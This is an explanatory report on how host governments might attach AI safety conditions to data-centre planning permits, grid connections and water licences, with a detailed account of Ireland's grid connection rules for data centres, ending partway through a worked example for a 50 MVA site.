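# Data-centre permits, grid access and water limits as ways for host states to set AI safety conditions

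## What a host state controls and what a training run needs

Companies train AI models in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised computers. A data centre needs land, a very large supply of electricity and often water. In most countries, a company can get these at that scale only if a public authority or a regulated utility agrees. The host state, meaning the country, state or province where the data centre stands, therefore has influence over the project before the company installs any chips. Host governments already use this influence to impose resource conditions, which are requirements about electricity, water, land or emissions. Ireland sets them for connections to its grid, and the Malaysian state of Johor sets them when it approves new sites.

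A government that can refuse a data centre electricity can also set terms for supplying it. A safety condition might require a company training a model there to announce a large training run in advance, assess its risks, admit outside testers or report incidents. Whether the host can impose such a condition depends partly on the law, which gives each permission a purpose that may not extend to AI safety. It also depends on what the host controls, when it controls it, and which company this gives it power over.

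The idea appeals to people who work on AI policy because compute is physical. Compute means computing capacity, or the total arithmetic used by a task, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, whereas governments can detect large clusters of AI chips, restrict access to them and measure their capacity. The paper's argument covers the whole supply chain, starting with the chip factories. A host state controls only the last stage, the data-centre building and its electricity and water supplies, but the building cannot be moved once it exists.

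### What the building contains, and what a training run asks of it

The basic equipment of a data centre has changed less than its scale. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes servers stacked in racks, a substation that lowers the voltage of the incoming supply, batteries that cover the first minutes of a power cut and diesel generators that then take over. Cooling uses roughly 10 to 30% of the electricity. Some systems pass the heat to the outside air, and others evaporate water in cooling towers. Fast fibre links connect the machines to each other and to the internet. A typical new data centre in 2023 had a capacity of about 20 megawatts (MW), and the largest AI site today has more than sixty times that.

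AI data centres are used for training and inference. A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces or substantially improves a model. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests or do work. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, and found that the compute used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It also estimates that the biggest runs draw more than 100 MW and that many last over 100 days. It expects the largest to need between 4,000 and 16,000 MW by 2030.

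Epoch AI divides the AI industry's power demand roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, and a single site can do all three at once. A site's use can also change after the host has approved it. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio began in 2017 as a conventional data centre and turned to advanced AI in early 2025. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported plans to expand it from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW. An authority that approved the data centre in 2017 would now have a training site that it had not approved in any meaningful sense.

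Developers prefer to train in one place because the chips must exchange data at every step. Many groups of chips process different shares of a batch of data, each group calculates a correction to the model's parameters, and the groups must combine their corrections before the next step begins. This is quick inside a data centre, and *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (Shah and Blier, 2026) gives link speeds there of 400 gigabits per second or more and delays of a few microseconds. Delays between distant sites are tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Exchanging full updates even once a second for a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take links of around ten terabits per second.

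A developer can split a training run across distant sites if it pays for a high-capacity network. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10,000 MW run across 23 American sites on a 4,800 km fibre network. Each step would take about five seconds and the exchange of corrections under a quarter of a second, so the run would last at most 5% longer. Every link would need thirty times the capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Google has already trained models across several campuses. Epoch AI still expects companies to fill large single sites first, because a scattered run has more points of failure and needs more sets of permits. Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to concentrate a run, which gives a host state some bargaining power,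 but they don't technically need to.

The table lists the five largest AI data centres by current IT power, which is the capacity available to the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI estimates this from satellite images, permits and other evidence. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%. The names of owners and users come from Epoch AI's data on individual sites.

| Site | Owner | User | IT power (MW) |
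|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 |

Such rankings go out of date quickly because the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will have 2,263 MW of power capacity in 2028, more than all the data centres in the United Kingdom combined have today.

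### The company that holds the permit and the company that trains the model

The table also shows why a host may deal with a company other than the one training the model. The operator runs the data centre, while the developer trains the model and may only rent the machines. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. In 2026 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic's suppliers included Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave. A third company may be involved through colocation, where one firm owns the building, power supply and cooling and another brings the hardware.

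Permits and connection agreements normally bind whoever owns or runs the site. A safety condition in one of them would therefore reach a developer renting the site only through the rental contract, to which the host state is not a party. The state may not even know who the tenant is. Epoch AI notes that satellite images don't always make clear who owns the chips or who uses them, and it lists no user for DayOne's Nusajaya site in Johor, one of the largest outside the United States.

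A second government, the home state, is usually involved too. This is the country whose law governs the company that owns the data centre or develops the model, and for most leading developers it is the United States. At Abilene the host and home state overlap, since Texas is the host and is part of the United States, OpenAI's home state. They are separate at Stargate UAE, where the Emirati company G42 owns a site meant for OpenAI. A demand from the UAE there would apply to a foreign developer that is already subject to US law.

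### The permissions a project needs

The names and order of the steps vary between countries. In England, a project first needs planning permission, normally from the local council. Councils must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of the UK Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). A company can instead opt into the regime for nationally significant infrastructure, in which a government minister, the Secretary of State, makes the decision.

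The decision depends on land-use matters such as the location, the size of the buildings, noise, traffic and landscape. Under the six tests in the government's guidance, *Use of planning conditions*, any condition must be necessary, relevant to planning, relevant to the development in question, enforceable, precise and reasonable in all other respects. The first two tests are the obvious obstacle to a condition about AI models.

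Conditions that a council writes into a planning permission continue to bind the site after construction. Adding new ones later is much harder. Section 97 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 allows a council to revoke or modify a permission, but the council is then liable to pay compensation, as Local Government Lawyer's *Challenges to revocation orders* explains. The power also lapses once the building work is finished or the change of use has taken place. After that, the council would need a separate order to stop an existing use, and would again have to pay compensation. In a 2012 case about student flats beside a gas store in Wolverhampton, the Supreme Court held that a council may consider the likely compensation when it decides whether to revoke a permission, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Ct issues key ruling on revocation of planning permissions and costs*.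 For a data centre worth billions, the compensation would probably deter a council from revoking.

In an environmental assessment, the applicant for a large project reports the likely significant effects on wildlife, water, air, climate and human health. The planning authority must weigh this report before making its decision. The assessment itself grants nothing that could later be revoked, so it has lasting force only through planning conditions, which the RSPB, a British conservation charity, describes as the means of securing measures to protect wildlife.

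For most projects, the grid connection is the hardest permission to get. A network company or public utility decides whether to grant it, under rules set by a regulator or government, after considering spare capacity, the cost of new lines and the stability of the system. Epoch AI found that requests in the United States for 200 MW or more took over 55 months to process. The resulting agreement sets a maximum import capacity, which is the most power the site may draw. An operator that wants more has to apply again, even after the site is built. For example, Elon Musk said in November that Colossus 2 was getting almost 1,000 MW more from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned utility. *SpaceX Colossus 2* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reported that the utility's last documented approval was for more than 100 MW.

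Clark and colleagues report that under Britain's voluntary Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, "strategic" projects that pass "strict tests" receive government help towards a quicker connection in this queue. The tests include investment in skills, which is as unrelated to power-line capacity as AI safety is, so the covenant suggests that a government could tie such help to safety conditions too. Because the covenant is voluntary, however, it does not show that a network company could refuse a connection on such grounds.

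Water matters more at some sites than at others. In England, a company that takes more than 20 cubic metres a day from a river or borehole generally needs an abstraction licence from the Environment Agency, which considers how much water is available and what the environment and other users need. New licences normally expire after a set number of years, so the agency can revise them regularly, and it can also vary or revoke a licence before then. A site on mains water deals with the local water company instead. Designers can avoid much of this by cooling with air, as they did at Abilene, but that usually takes more electricity.

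Central government mostly controls investment approval and tax incentives, though in a federation the states control them in part. Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block an acquisition or attach conditions to it, but only to protect national security, and they can rarely reopen a deal they have cleared. Governments have more freedom with incentives, because they can usually choose what to ask in exchange for a benefit and withdraw it if the company breaks the terms. Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax in return for a minimum investment or number of jobs, and the UK offers lower energy bills in its AI Growth Zones. However, a company that dislikes the terms can forgo the benefit and build anyway.

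### Refusing, delaying, conditioning and switching off

Refusing a project is the bluntest use of these powers. It is also an odd way to pursue safety, because the host state loses all influence over the training run, which will probably happen somewhere else.

Delay can hurt nearly as much in an industry this fast. If the record for the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will double almost eight times during a 55-month wait for a grid connection. In the United States, local and regional governments are the ones now using delay. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that Cochise County, Arizona, is due to vote on 9 December on a SpaceX campus of up to 6,000 MW, and that the state's attorney general has asked the county to wait. In July, New York's governor issued an executive order that amounts to a moratorium on very large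 data centres. AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers* reported that by early December the state had not decided whether the order covered a 500 MW project near Tonawanda Seneca land.

A condition lets the project go ahead if the company meets certain terms, and it is the only one of the four uses that could produce a risk assessment or an outside test. It works best before construction, when the company has not yet spent its money and the authority can still refuse the project. Once the site is running, leaving would be expensive for the company, but the authority has narrower legal powers and may have to pay compensation if it uses them.

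Cutting a site's power is the only step that acts directly on a training run already under way. Grid operators cut or reduce supply in emergencies, and some connection agreements allow for this. Norris and colleagues (2025), cited by Epoch AI, found that the existing American grid could take 76,000 MW of new data centres if the sites throttled their chips for about 22 hours a year. An interruption of that length does little harm to a training run, because developers regularly save its state and can resume from the last copy. A long shutdown would be a real sanction, but it would affect every tenant, including those that only serve customers. A utility would also need a legal ground for it, such as unpaid bills or a breach of the agreement.

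On-site generation weakens the threat further. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by measuredai, describes how the Colossus sites developed around their own 1,200 MW gas plant, and Britain will let "exceptionally strategic" data centres run on gas turbines while they wait for a grid connection. The turbines also need permits, usually for air pollution, so the operator still needs approval, but from a different authority.

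National and local governments control different permissions, so it matters a good deal which one sets a safety condition. Counties, councils and states tend to control land, and often water. National governments screen foreign investment and can often change the rules that lower governments follow, as the UK did when it let data centres bypass the local council. A county's safety condition would therefore last only as long as the governments above it allowed. A county or state can also set conditions only within its own borders. The Colossus buildings stand on both sides of the line between Tennessee and Mississippi, so neither state can set terms for the whole cluster.

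## Three views on safety conditions set by host states

People disagree about whether a host state should use these permissions to make AI safer, and whether it could. Some researchers think that hosting data centres gives a state real power over AI. Others want permits for land, electricity and water to cover only those resources, and any rules on AI models to come from elsewhere. Analysts who have traced who runs the world's data centres doubt that hosts have much power, because other governments have authority over the chips, operators and developers.

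### Hosting as a source of power

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) make the best-developed case for the power of host states. They compare the ways a government can impose rules on AI companies. The United States has authority over most of the leading developers, and the European Union has authority over a market they want to sell in. Most countries have neither advantage, but every state has authority over the buildings, machines and people on its own territory, which they call the most enforceable form of jurisdiction. A government that makes rules for computers in another country may find them hard to enforce, and the other country may contest them. If the computers are on its own territory, it can send an inspector or go to its own courts.

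A host could use this authority when a developer sends its code and data to a local data centre. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that it could require an audit of the algorithms and data, and certification under local rules, before allowing training to start. Such a rule would affect people far outside the host's borders, because companies can sell a finished model anywhere. The auditor could examine the training data and the developer's plans, but could not test what the model can do, because it would not exist yet. Testing would require a second check during or after training.

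To find out which countries could do this, the researchers took a census of six large cloud companies in October 2023: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. These companies sell computing by "region", a cluster of linked data centres near a particular city. The researchers recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each region. They treated the A100 (launched in 2020) and the H100 (2023) as chips for training, and the older V100 (2017) as more useful for inference. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the three chips. The researchers then sorted the world's countries into three classes.

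| Class | AI chips for rent in October 2023 | Countries | Examples | What a host could influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100 | 17, including the US and China | Ireland, UK, India, Singapore | The training of new models |
| Compute South | V100 only | 13 | Malaysia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia | Which finished models run locally |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | United Arab Emirates, Norway, Kenya | Neither |

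Some of these classifications are out of date. The census put the Emirates in the Compute Desert and Malaysia in the Compute South, yet the Emirates now have a site meant for OpenAI, and Johor has one of the largest data centres outside the United States. A country can evidently move up within about three years. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the researchers' follow-up census in 2025 found that 24 countries had chips for training.

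The classes also exaggerate how many countries could host a leading training run. The researchers counted regions because cloud companies keep the number of chips secret, so a region with a few A100s counts as much as one with thousands. The experts they interviewed agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type. The census also left out Google's own AI chips and companies' private clusters. A country in the Compute North could therefore host some training, but its membership doesn't show that a developer needs to train there.

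Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, apply similar reasoning to the global south. They object that work on catastrophic AI risk concentrates on the United States, China and Europe, as if other countries had no influence. If developers keep training through cloud services, and some of the crucial data centres are in countries such as India or Singapore, then those countries' domestic rules will automatically matter. The argument depends on both conditions holding, and on the view that AI governance is only as strong as its weakest link, so that one permissive host could undo the caution of all the others. On that view, a host has a reason to set conditions even if it doesn't aim to lead.

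US politicians have already tried to use data-centre construction to obtain AI safety rules. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a Senate bill announced in March 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed several laws. These would have to protect workers, electricity customers and the environment, and require the federal government to review AI products and approve them as safe before release. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

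The bill differs from a safety condition in a permit. It would stop every project, including those of careful companies, to put pressure on the legislature. The approval it seeks also covers the release of a product, not the training run. Congress could regulate most leading developers directly, without restricting construction. Countries such as Ireland and Malaysia could not do that as easily, and the data centre may be the only part of the process they can regulate.

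### The fairness argument

Supporters of host-state conditions also argue that hosts deserve a say, however much power they turn out to have. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the United States and China build most frontier models, but the risks reach everyone. They use "AI middle power" for a country or bloc that has no frontier developer but still matters as a market or rule-maker. Each must govern models made by companies it can neither license nor tax. Wú told TIME that countries in the global south may come to rely on AI from the north without having a say in how it works.

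The argument has two premises: a catastrophe caused by AI would harm people in every country, including those who had no part in building the AI, and people whom others expose to a grave risk have a claim to take part in the decision. It follows that the developer and its home government should not decide alone how much risk a training run may carry. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* lists human extinction among the possible outcomes and urges everyone who cares about people in the Global South to use whatever leverage they have. Johnson (2026), in *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?*, reports that the United Nations also believes all countries should help decide how to govern AI.

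Political philosophers call the second premise the all-affected principle. A forerunner is the Roman law maxim that when guardians share responsibility for one child, what touches all of them in the same way needs the approval of all. Medieval lawyers often used a weaker version, in which a court had to summon and hear everyone affected but did not need their consent. For data centres, giving everyone at risk a veto would stop almost every training run. A right to a hearing fits the milder safety conditions quite well, since advance notice, outside testing and incident reports would give a host's public information and a chance to object.

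*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to answer the objection that nobody has shown the catastrophic risk to be real. The principle applies where the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, and the paper concludes that it would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence. Sunstein also wants governments to choose the methods that cost least, which makes a reporting duty easier to defend than a moratorium.

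The fairness argument doesn't favour hosts in particular. A person in Kenya has as much to lose from an AI catastrophe as a person in Ireland, but only the Irish government has a large data-centre industry to bargain with. Strictly, the argument supports a say for everyone, through a treaty or an international body. A host that set conditions could claim to act for people elsewhere, but those people did not choose its government and cannot remove it. The argument therefore justifies a host in speaking up, but does not settle whether hosting is a good way to distribute influence.

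### Keeping resource permits to resources

In September 2026, the British government rejected every request in Cottle-Hunkin's petition, *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS*. The petition asked for a halt to approvals for data centres and battery storage sites outside the government's AI Growth Zones. It also asked for rural impact assessments and an investigation into the financing of every proposal. The government replied that planning decisions already take account of effects on the environment, heritage and local communities. For the largest projects, it said a forthcoming policy statement would cover matters such as grid connection, water use, environmental effects and local benefits. It left threats to national security to the separate law on acquisitions.

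The petitioners worried about farmland and foreign money, so the government was not ruling on AI safety, but its reply shows the logic of this position. Each law deals with its own kind of harm, and the planning system does not handle harms from the model a company intends to train.

One reason for the division is expertise. A planning committee can understand a traffic survey and a water agency employs hydrologists, but neither has staff who can tell whether a training run might produce a model that helps someone build a weapon. Johnson reports that the Moroccan minister Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni told the UN's first summit on AI governance, in July 2026, that even AI researchers sometimes lack the tools to understand AI systems. National governments have not made up for this. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every body set up to evaluate AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied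 lacks the power to act on what it finds.

Another objection is that voters elect local councillors to decide what happens to a piece of land, and a council has no obvious right to settle a question that concerns the whole world. These objections are strongest against an authority that tries to judge models itself. They are weaker against a permit that requires only a certificate from a competent national body, because the council would just need to check that the certificate existed.

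A second reason is the risk of arbitrary demands. A company that badly needs a grid connection will agree to a great deal to get one, and the officials who grant it may be tempted to take advantage of this. The English tests for planning conditions protect companies from such demands. Without them, a council that feared AI could demand a safety assessment, and another could demand that a company's chatbot describe the council's leaders more favourably. A repressive government could ask to inspect a model's data and call the request a safety measure.

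Investors object that they need to know the rules before they commit billions to a site. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an American industry group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". Even narrower rules can hold up projects. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public reports on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that 12% had met a serious setback, such as a delay, a cancellation or trouble finding customers. The most commonly reported causes were politics or regulation in the host country, and shortages of money, energy, skilled people or chips. The share of projects with serious setbacks was 30% in Malaysia, 27% in Ireland and 25% in the Netherlands, where environmental rules were a consistent cause.

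These figures support the investors' complaint only in part. They rest on small numbers of projects in each country, and they mix the effects of regulation with those of weak grids and lack of funds. They also don't show that companies stayed away. Johor, for example, attracted a very large site despite Malaysia's record. The figures do suggest that hosts already impose a good deal of uncertainty through resource conditions, and that a vague safety condition would add to it.

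People who want permits to cover only resources can still support AI regulation. Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, want to hold companies accountable by other means. A legislature could place duties directly on the developer, as the European Union's AI Act does for general-purpose models. Such a duty has an advantage over a permit condition because it can apply to a model wherever the developer trained it. Sanders's bill partly reflects this reasoning, since it would have the federal government, not a county, decide whether an AI product is safe.

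The better law that this advice relies on usually doesn't exist. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were in binding law, and that none of the jurisdictions outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. If a host state without such a law leaves safety to legislation, it sets no safety conditions until a law is passed. Supporters of a strict division can accept this and still argue that the state should write the missing law, since a planning officer who improvises a substitute would probably do it badly.

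### Authority without control

Richardson and colleagues question an assumption behind both positions so far, that a host could impose a safety condition if it chose to. They distinguish jurisdiction, a government's legal claim to make and apply rules, from control, its practical ability to get what it asks for. It might ask for access to data, a limit on how a company uses its machines, or compliance with a regulation. A government with jurisdiction gains control only if it can enforce its rules, the company cooperates, and agreements with other governments allow it.

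More than one government can have jurisdiction over the same data centre. Under international law, the host state has authority over what happens within its borders (the territorial principle), and a company's home state has authority over it wherever it acts (the nationality principle). The United States already uses the nationality principle to demand data that American companies store abroad. Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledge that the nationality of cloud companies matters and that their census left it out.

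The review of 775 projects tries to measure the part they left out. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries, found them in 123, and recorded who operated each one. The data run to the third quarter of 2024 and cover about $360 billion of existing and planned investment. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects that reported a use for AI, the American share of the value was 56%. Projects operated by companies from the host country made up 11% of the total value. Every AI project whose processors the researchers could identify used American designs.

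Richardson and colleagues then estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could claim some authority over. About 54% of it is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the remaining 46%, the total is 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that capacity rises in proportion to investment. Data on Chinese projects are also thin, which may make the American share look too large. But the researchers could not identify the operator for 36% of the value, and some of those operators may be American.

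A host can reduce this dependence by using domestic companies, but it cannot easily remove it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese project to develop AI for robots and industry, in which 44 companies and organisations have invested. The developers and data are Japanese, but the planned cluster needs about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction. Brookings warns that a country in this position may lose practical control even though it remains formally sovereign. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users until the government lifted the controls, and no host state could have prevented the suspension.

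Several other analysts reach similar conclusions about countries that don't build leading models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a country that depends on foreign companies for AI may find its access restricted or revoked. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that if a country has no computing capacity to fall back on, whoever controls its chips or models can ignore its rules when they matter most. The paper therefore recommends that countries pool a modest amount of capacity to make their rules credible. According to Schwab and colleagues, the policy writer Anton Leicht goes further, arguing that domestic rules in middle powers never did much to constrain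 frontier developers and are now counterproductive, and that these countries should regulate the use of AI instead.

This argument makes a strong case that hosts are dependent, but it can understate their power. One government's jurisdiction does not cancel another's. An American company that runs a data centre in Ireland has to obey both Irish and American law, and the two conflict only if the United States forbids something that Ireland requires. The 76% figure counts places where the United States could make a claim, but does not measure whether it would use one to block a safety test. Hosts also keep physical control over land and power lines. The setbacks recorded by Richardson and colleagues show that host-country politics can delay or stop a project, whoever owns the chips.

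Stopping a project is easier, however, than directing a training run. To enforce a safety condition, a host needs accurate information about a model from a developer whose staff and records may all be in another country. Refusing a building permit will not produce that information unless the developer values the site enough to cooperate. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes a middle position for "technological swing states", which have ties to both the United States and China without a firm commitment to either. It describes these states as having substantial power but no ability to coerce. Such a host could offer land, energy or capital in exchange for safety terms, but would have to accept that the company might refuse.

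### Four questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement depends on factual and legal claims that the three positions assume but do not establish. One question is whether a permitting authority may lawfully ask about AI models. People who want permits to cover only resources say that existing law rules this out for good reasons. Those who see hosting as a source of leverage can reply that a national legislature can change the law, although a county or a state within a federation may not be able to.

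The effect of a safety condition also depends on how much a developer would accept to keep a particular site rather than move its training elsewhere. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that developers can generally get round a local ban by changing location. A condition is less restrictive than a ban, so it gives a company less reason to leave. But experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that developers in other countries could usually send their training to American data centres without much loss of performance.

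Checking compliance is another problem. A host can see a building and measure its electricity use, but a safety condition concerns the model inside. The host would need to know which company was training a model, when the training run began and whether the test results it received were for the real model. Without this information, it could not tell a careless developer from a careful one that had signed the same promises.

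A company's home state might welcome a host state's condition, ignore it or order the company to refuse it. Brookings expects Washington to react even to a cautious joint effort by middle powers to depend less on American AI. Rival host states could copy the condition or advertise that they have none.

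## Ireland's conditions on connecting to the electricity grid

Ireland already attaches expensive conditions to grid connections for data centres. Under rules from December 2025, a company connecting a large new site must provide a power plant and arrange for new wind or solar farms. These conditions concern resources rather than AI safety, but they show how much a host state can demand in return for electricity and how it can penalise a company that falls short.

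### Why the grid came under pressure

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, according to the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). Their share reached 23% in 2025, after their consumption rose by 10% in a year, according to official statistics reported in the Irish Examiner's *Data centre power surge equivalent to adding 160,000 homes to grid*. Ireland is an outlier in the European Union. *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, a law firm briefing by Philip Lee, cites European Commission estimates that data centres used 18% of electricity in Ireland in 2022, compared with 5.2% in the Netherlands, 3% in Germany and 2.2% in France.

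EirGrid, the state company that runs Ireland's high-voltage grid, forecasts that the country's data centres will use 14.6 terawatt-hours in 2034, up from 9.4 in 2025. That would be 31% of national demand. The forecast counts only data centres that already have connection contracts. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee heard a higher projection of about 35% by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

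In June 2026, The Irish Times reported on a government-backed policy of accommodating up to 5,800 MW of additional data centres by 2040 (*Data centre electricity demand could exceed power usage of entire country*). These could use as much power as all other customers in the country combined. Hannah Daly, a professor of sustainable energy at University College Cork, co-wrote a working paper on the plan for parliament's AI committee. According to the paper, the 5,800 MW figure came from talks with stakeholders and is not a definitive forecast.

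Philip Lee reports that 97% of Irish data centres are in Dublin, and that data centres use roughly half of the metered electricity in Dublin and neighbouring Meath. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) traces this concentration to power lines built in the 1970s and 1980s, including two large circuits from the Moneypoint power station to Dublin. These lines gave Dublin far more spare capacity than the rest of the country, and data centres have since used it up.

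The concentration is risky because the grid is small and isolated. Peak demand for the whole island is about 7,500 MW, and Ireland has no alternating-current link to the European grid that could help absorb a shock. When a fault makes the voltage dip, most data centres automatically switch from the grid to their own backup supplies. If many do this at once, supply suddenly exceeds demand, which disturbs the whole system. EirGrid has recorded several such events.

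Short-circuit current also limits where power plants can connect in Dublin. During a fault, nearby generators feed a surge of current into it, and circuit breakers must be strong enough to interrupt the surge. In parts of Dublin the possible surge is already too close to what the breakers can handle, so EirGrid cannot add ordinary power plants to much of the local network until it has built new lines. This limit later became very important because the CRU's main condition is that data centres bring power plants with them.

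### A moratorium that nobody declared

Until 2021, EirGrid's terms for data centres were fairly loose. A company could improve its chances of connecting in a crowded area by offering to generate some of its own power, but it did not have to, and nobody checked its compliance after it connected. By mid-2021, data centres were using about 14% of the country's electricity. According to Philip Lee, the CRU considered a formal moratorium but rejected it as contrary to government policy.

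On 23 November 2021, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) issued a direction to EirGrid and to ESB Networks, which runs the lower-voltage local network. In a parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2022), the responsible minister denied having any role in grid connections and pointed to section 34 of the Electricity Regulation Act 1999, which allows the CRU to direct the two companies on the terms of access to the grid. The power to set conditions therefore lies with an independent regulator, which answers to a parliamentary committee.

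Under the direction, the grid companies had to consider whether an applicant's site was in a constrained area, where the network was short of capacity. They also had to consider whether the applicant could provide dispatchable generation, which can be turned on when the grid needs it, and whether it could reduce its consumption on request. None of these criteria amounts to a ban. However, William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections* explains that the CRU first proposed in June to use the criteria to decide which applications to prioritise, but in November allowed an offer only if connecting the site would be consistent with the needs of the electricity system.

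Every applicant could fail under the November direction, whereas a simple ranking would always have put someone first. Most companies wanted to build around Dublin, where capacity was scarcest, and the direction did not specify conditions that would guarantee them an offer if met. The law firm William Fry calls the result a de facto moratorium, and DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) describes a long period in which data centres received few new offers.

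The episode shows that a regulator can largely halt new connections with a few criteria and no new legislation. The direction held back demand but probably added little supply, because a company without a connection offer had no reason to build a power plant or pay for a wind farm. The CRU spent the next four years consulting on a replacement.

### What a new data centre must provide

The CRU published its replacement policy on 12 December 2025. It applies only to data centres, not to factories that need as much electricity. The obligations depend on a site's maximum import capacity, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA). One MVA is roughly one megawatt.

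| Maximum import capacity | Generation or storage | Renewable electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 MVA | None | None |
| 1 MVA to just under 10 MVA | A unit sharing the site's own grid connection | At least 80% of annual demand |
| 10 MVA or more | A dispatchable unit on site or nearby, with its own connection and meter | At least 80% of annual demand |

A company cannot avoid these thresholds by splitting a large project into smaller ones, because the grid companies add the parts together. An existing site also loses its exemption if an expansion takes it to 1 MVA or more.

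After "de-rating", the generation or storage must match the data centre's full maximum import capacity, which is the most power it could take from the grid. De-rating means that the grid companies count only the part of a unit's capacity that they can expect to have when supplies are short, because power plants break down and batteries run out. The unit must be new, sell its electricity on the wholesale market, and be free to run at any time outside routine maintenance. Emergency diesel generators would not qualify.

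In return, the site no longer has to obey the special orders for large customers to cut demand in an emergency. William Fry notes that the site could still lose power if the grid company had to disconnect customers in a crisis.

The condition also makes these power plants harder to finance. Irish generators can earn payments for being available, and a new plant normally gets a ten-year contract for this. The CRU allows plants tied to data centres to bid only for one-year contracts, as Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) points out. Philip Lee warns that data-centre tenants may pay for the plants through higher fees. Those tenants could include AI developers, so a condition that binds only the operator can still raise a developer's costs.

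The renewable electricity must come from new projects in the Republic of Ireland that receive no state support. A company can build its own wind or solar farms or sign a long-term contract to buy power from someone else's. It has six years from the day the data centre first draws power to reach 80%. EirGrid measures the share over a year, so a site can run on gas power through a windless week and make up for it later.

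The grid companies must also assess each location separately. An area counts as constrained if it would need new grid infrastructure to take the new site. EirGrid's *Data Centre Technical Assessment* (2026) applies this strictly, treating an area as constrained if the project would overload any piece of equipment by more than 1 MW. A company cannot make up for a constrained location by offering more wind farms.

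### What a 50 MVA site would need

A developer that wanted a 50 MVA connection would apply to EirGrid, which handles connections of 20 MVA or more. In this simplified example, 50 MVA equals 50 MW and the site runs at full power all year.

The developer first needs a power plant. The CRU calculated that a 30 MVA data centre requires about 34.8 MW of dispatchable generation, or 1.16 MW per MVA. At the same ratio, a 50 MVA site needs 58 MW.

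It then needs about 350 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of renewable electricity a year, which is 80% of the 438 GWh the site would use (50 MW × 8,760 hours). EirGrid's illustrations assume that a wind farm produces 40% of its theoretical maximum over a year and a solar farm 20%, though EirGrid describes both figures as very optimistic. EirGrid also sometimes tells wind and solar farms to produce less because the grid cannot use all the power available. In one of its examples, this reduces a solar farm's output by 7%.

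| What the developer must build or buy | Calculation | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchable plant | 50 × 1.16 | 58 MW |
| Wind farms | 350 GWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 40%) | 100 MW |
| Or solar farms | 350 GWh ÷ (8,760 hours × 20%) | 200 MW |
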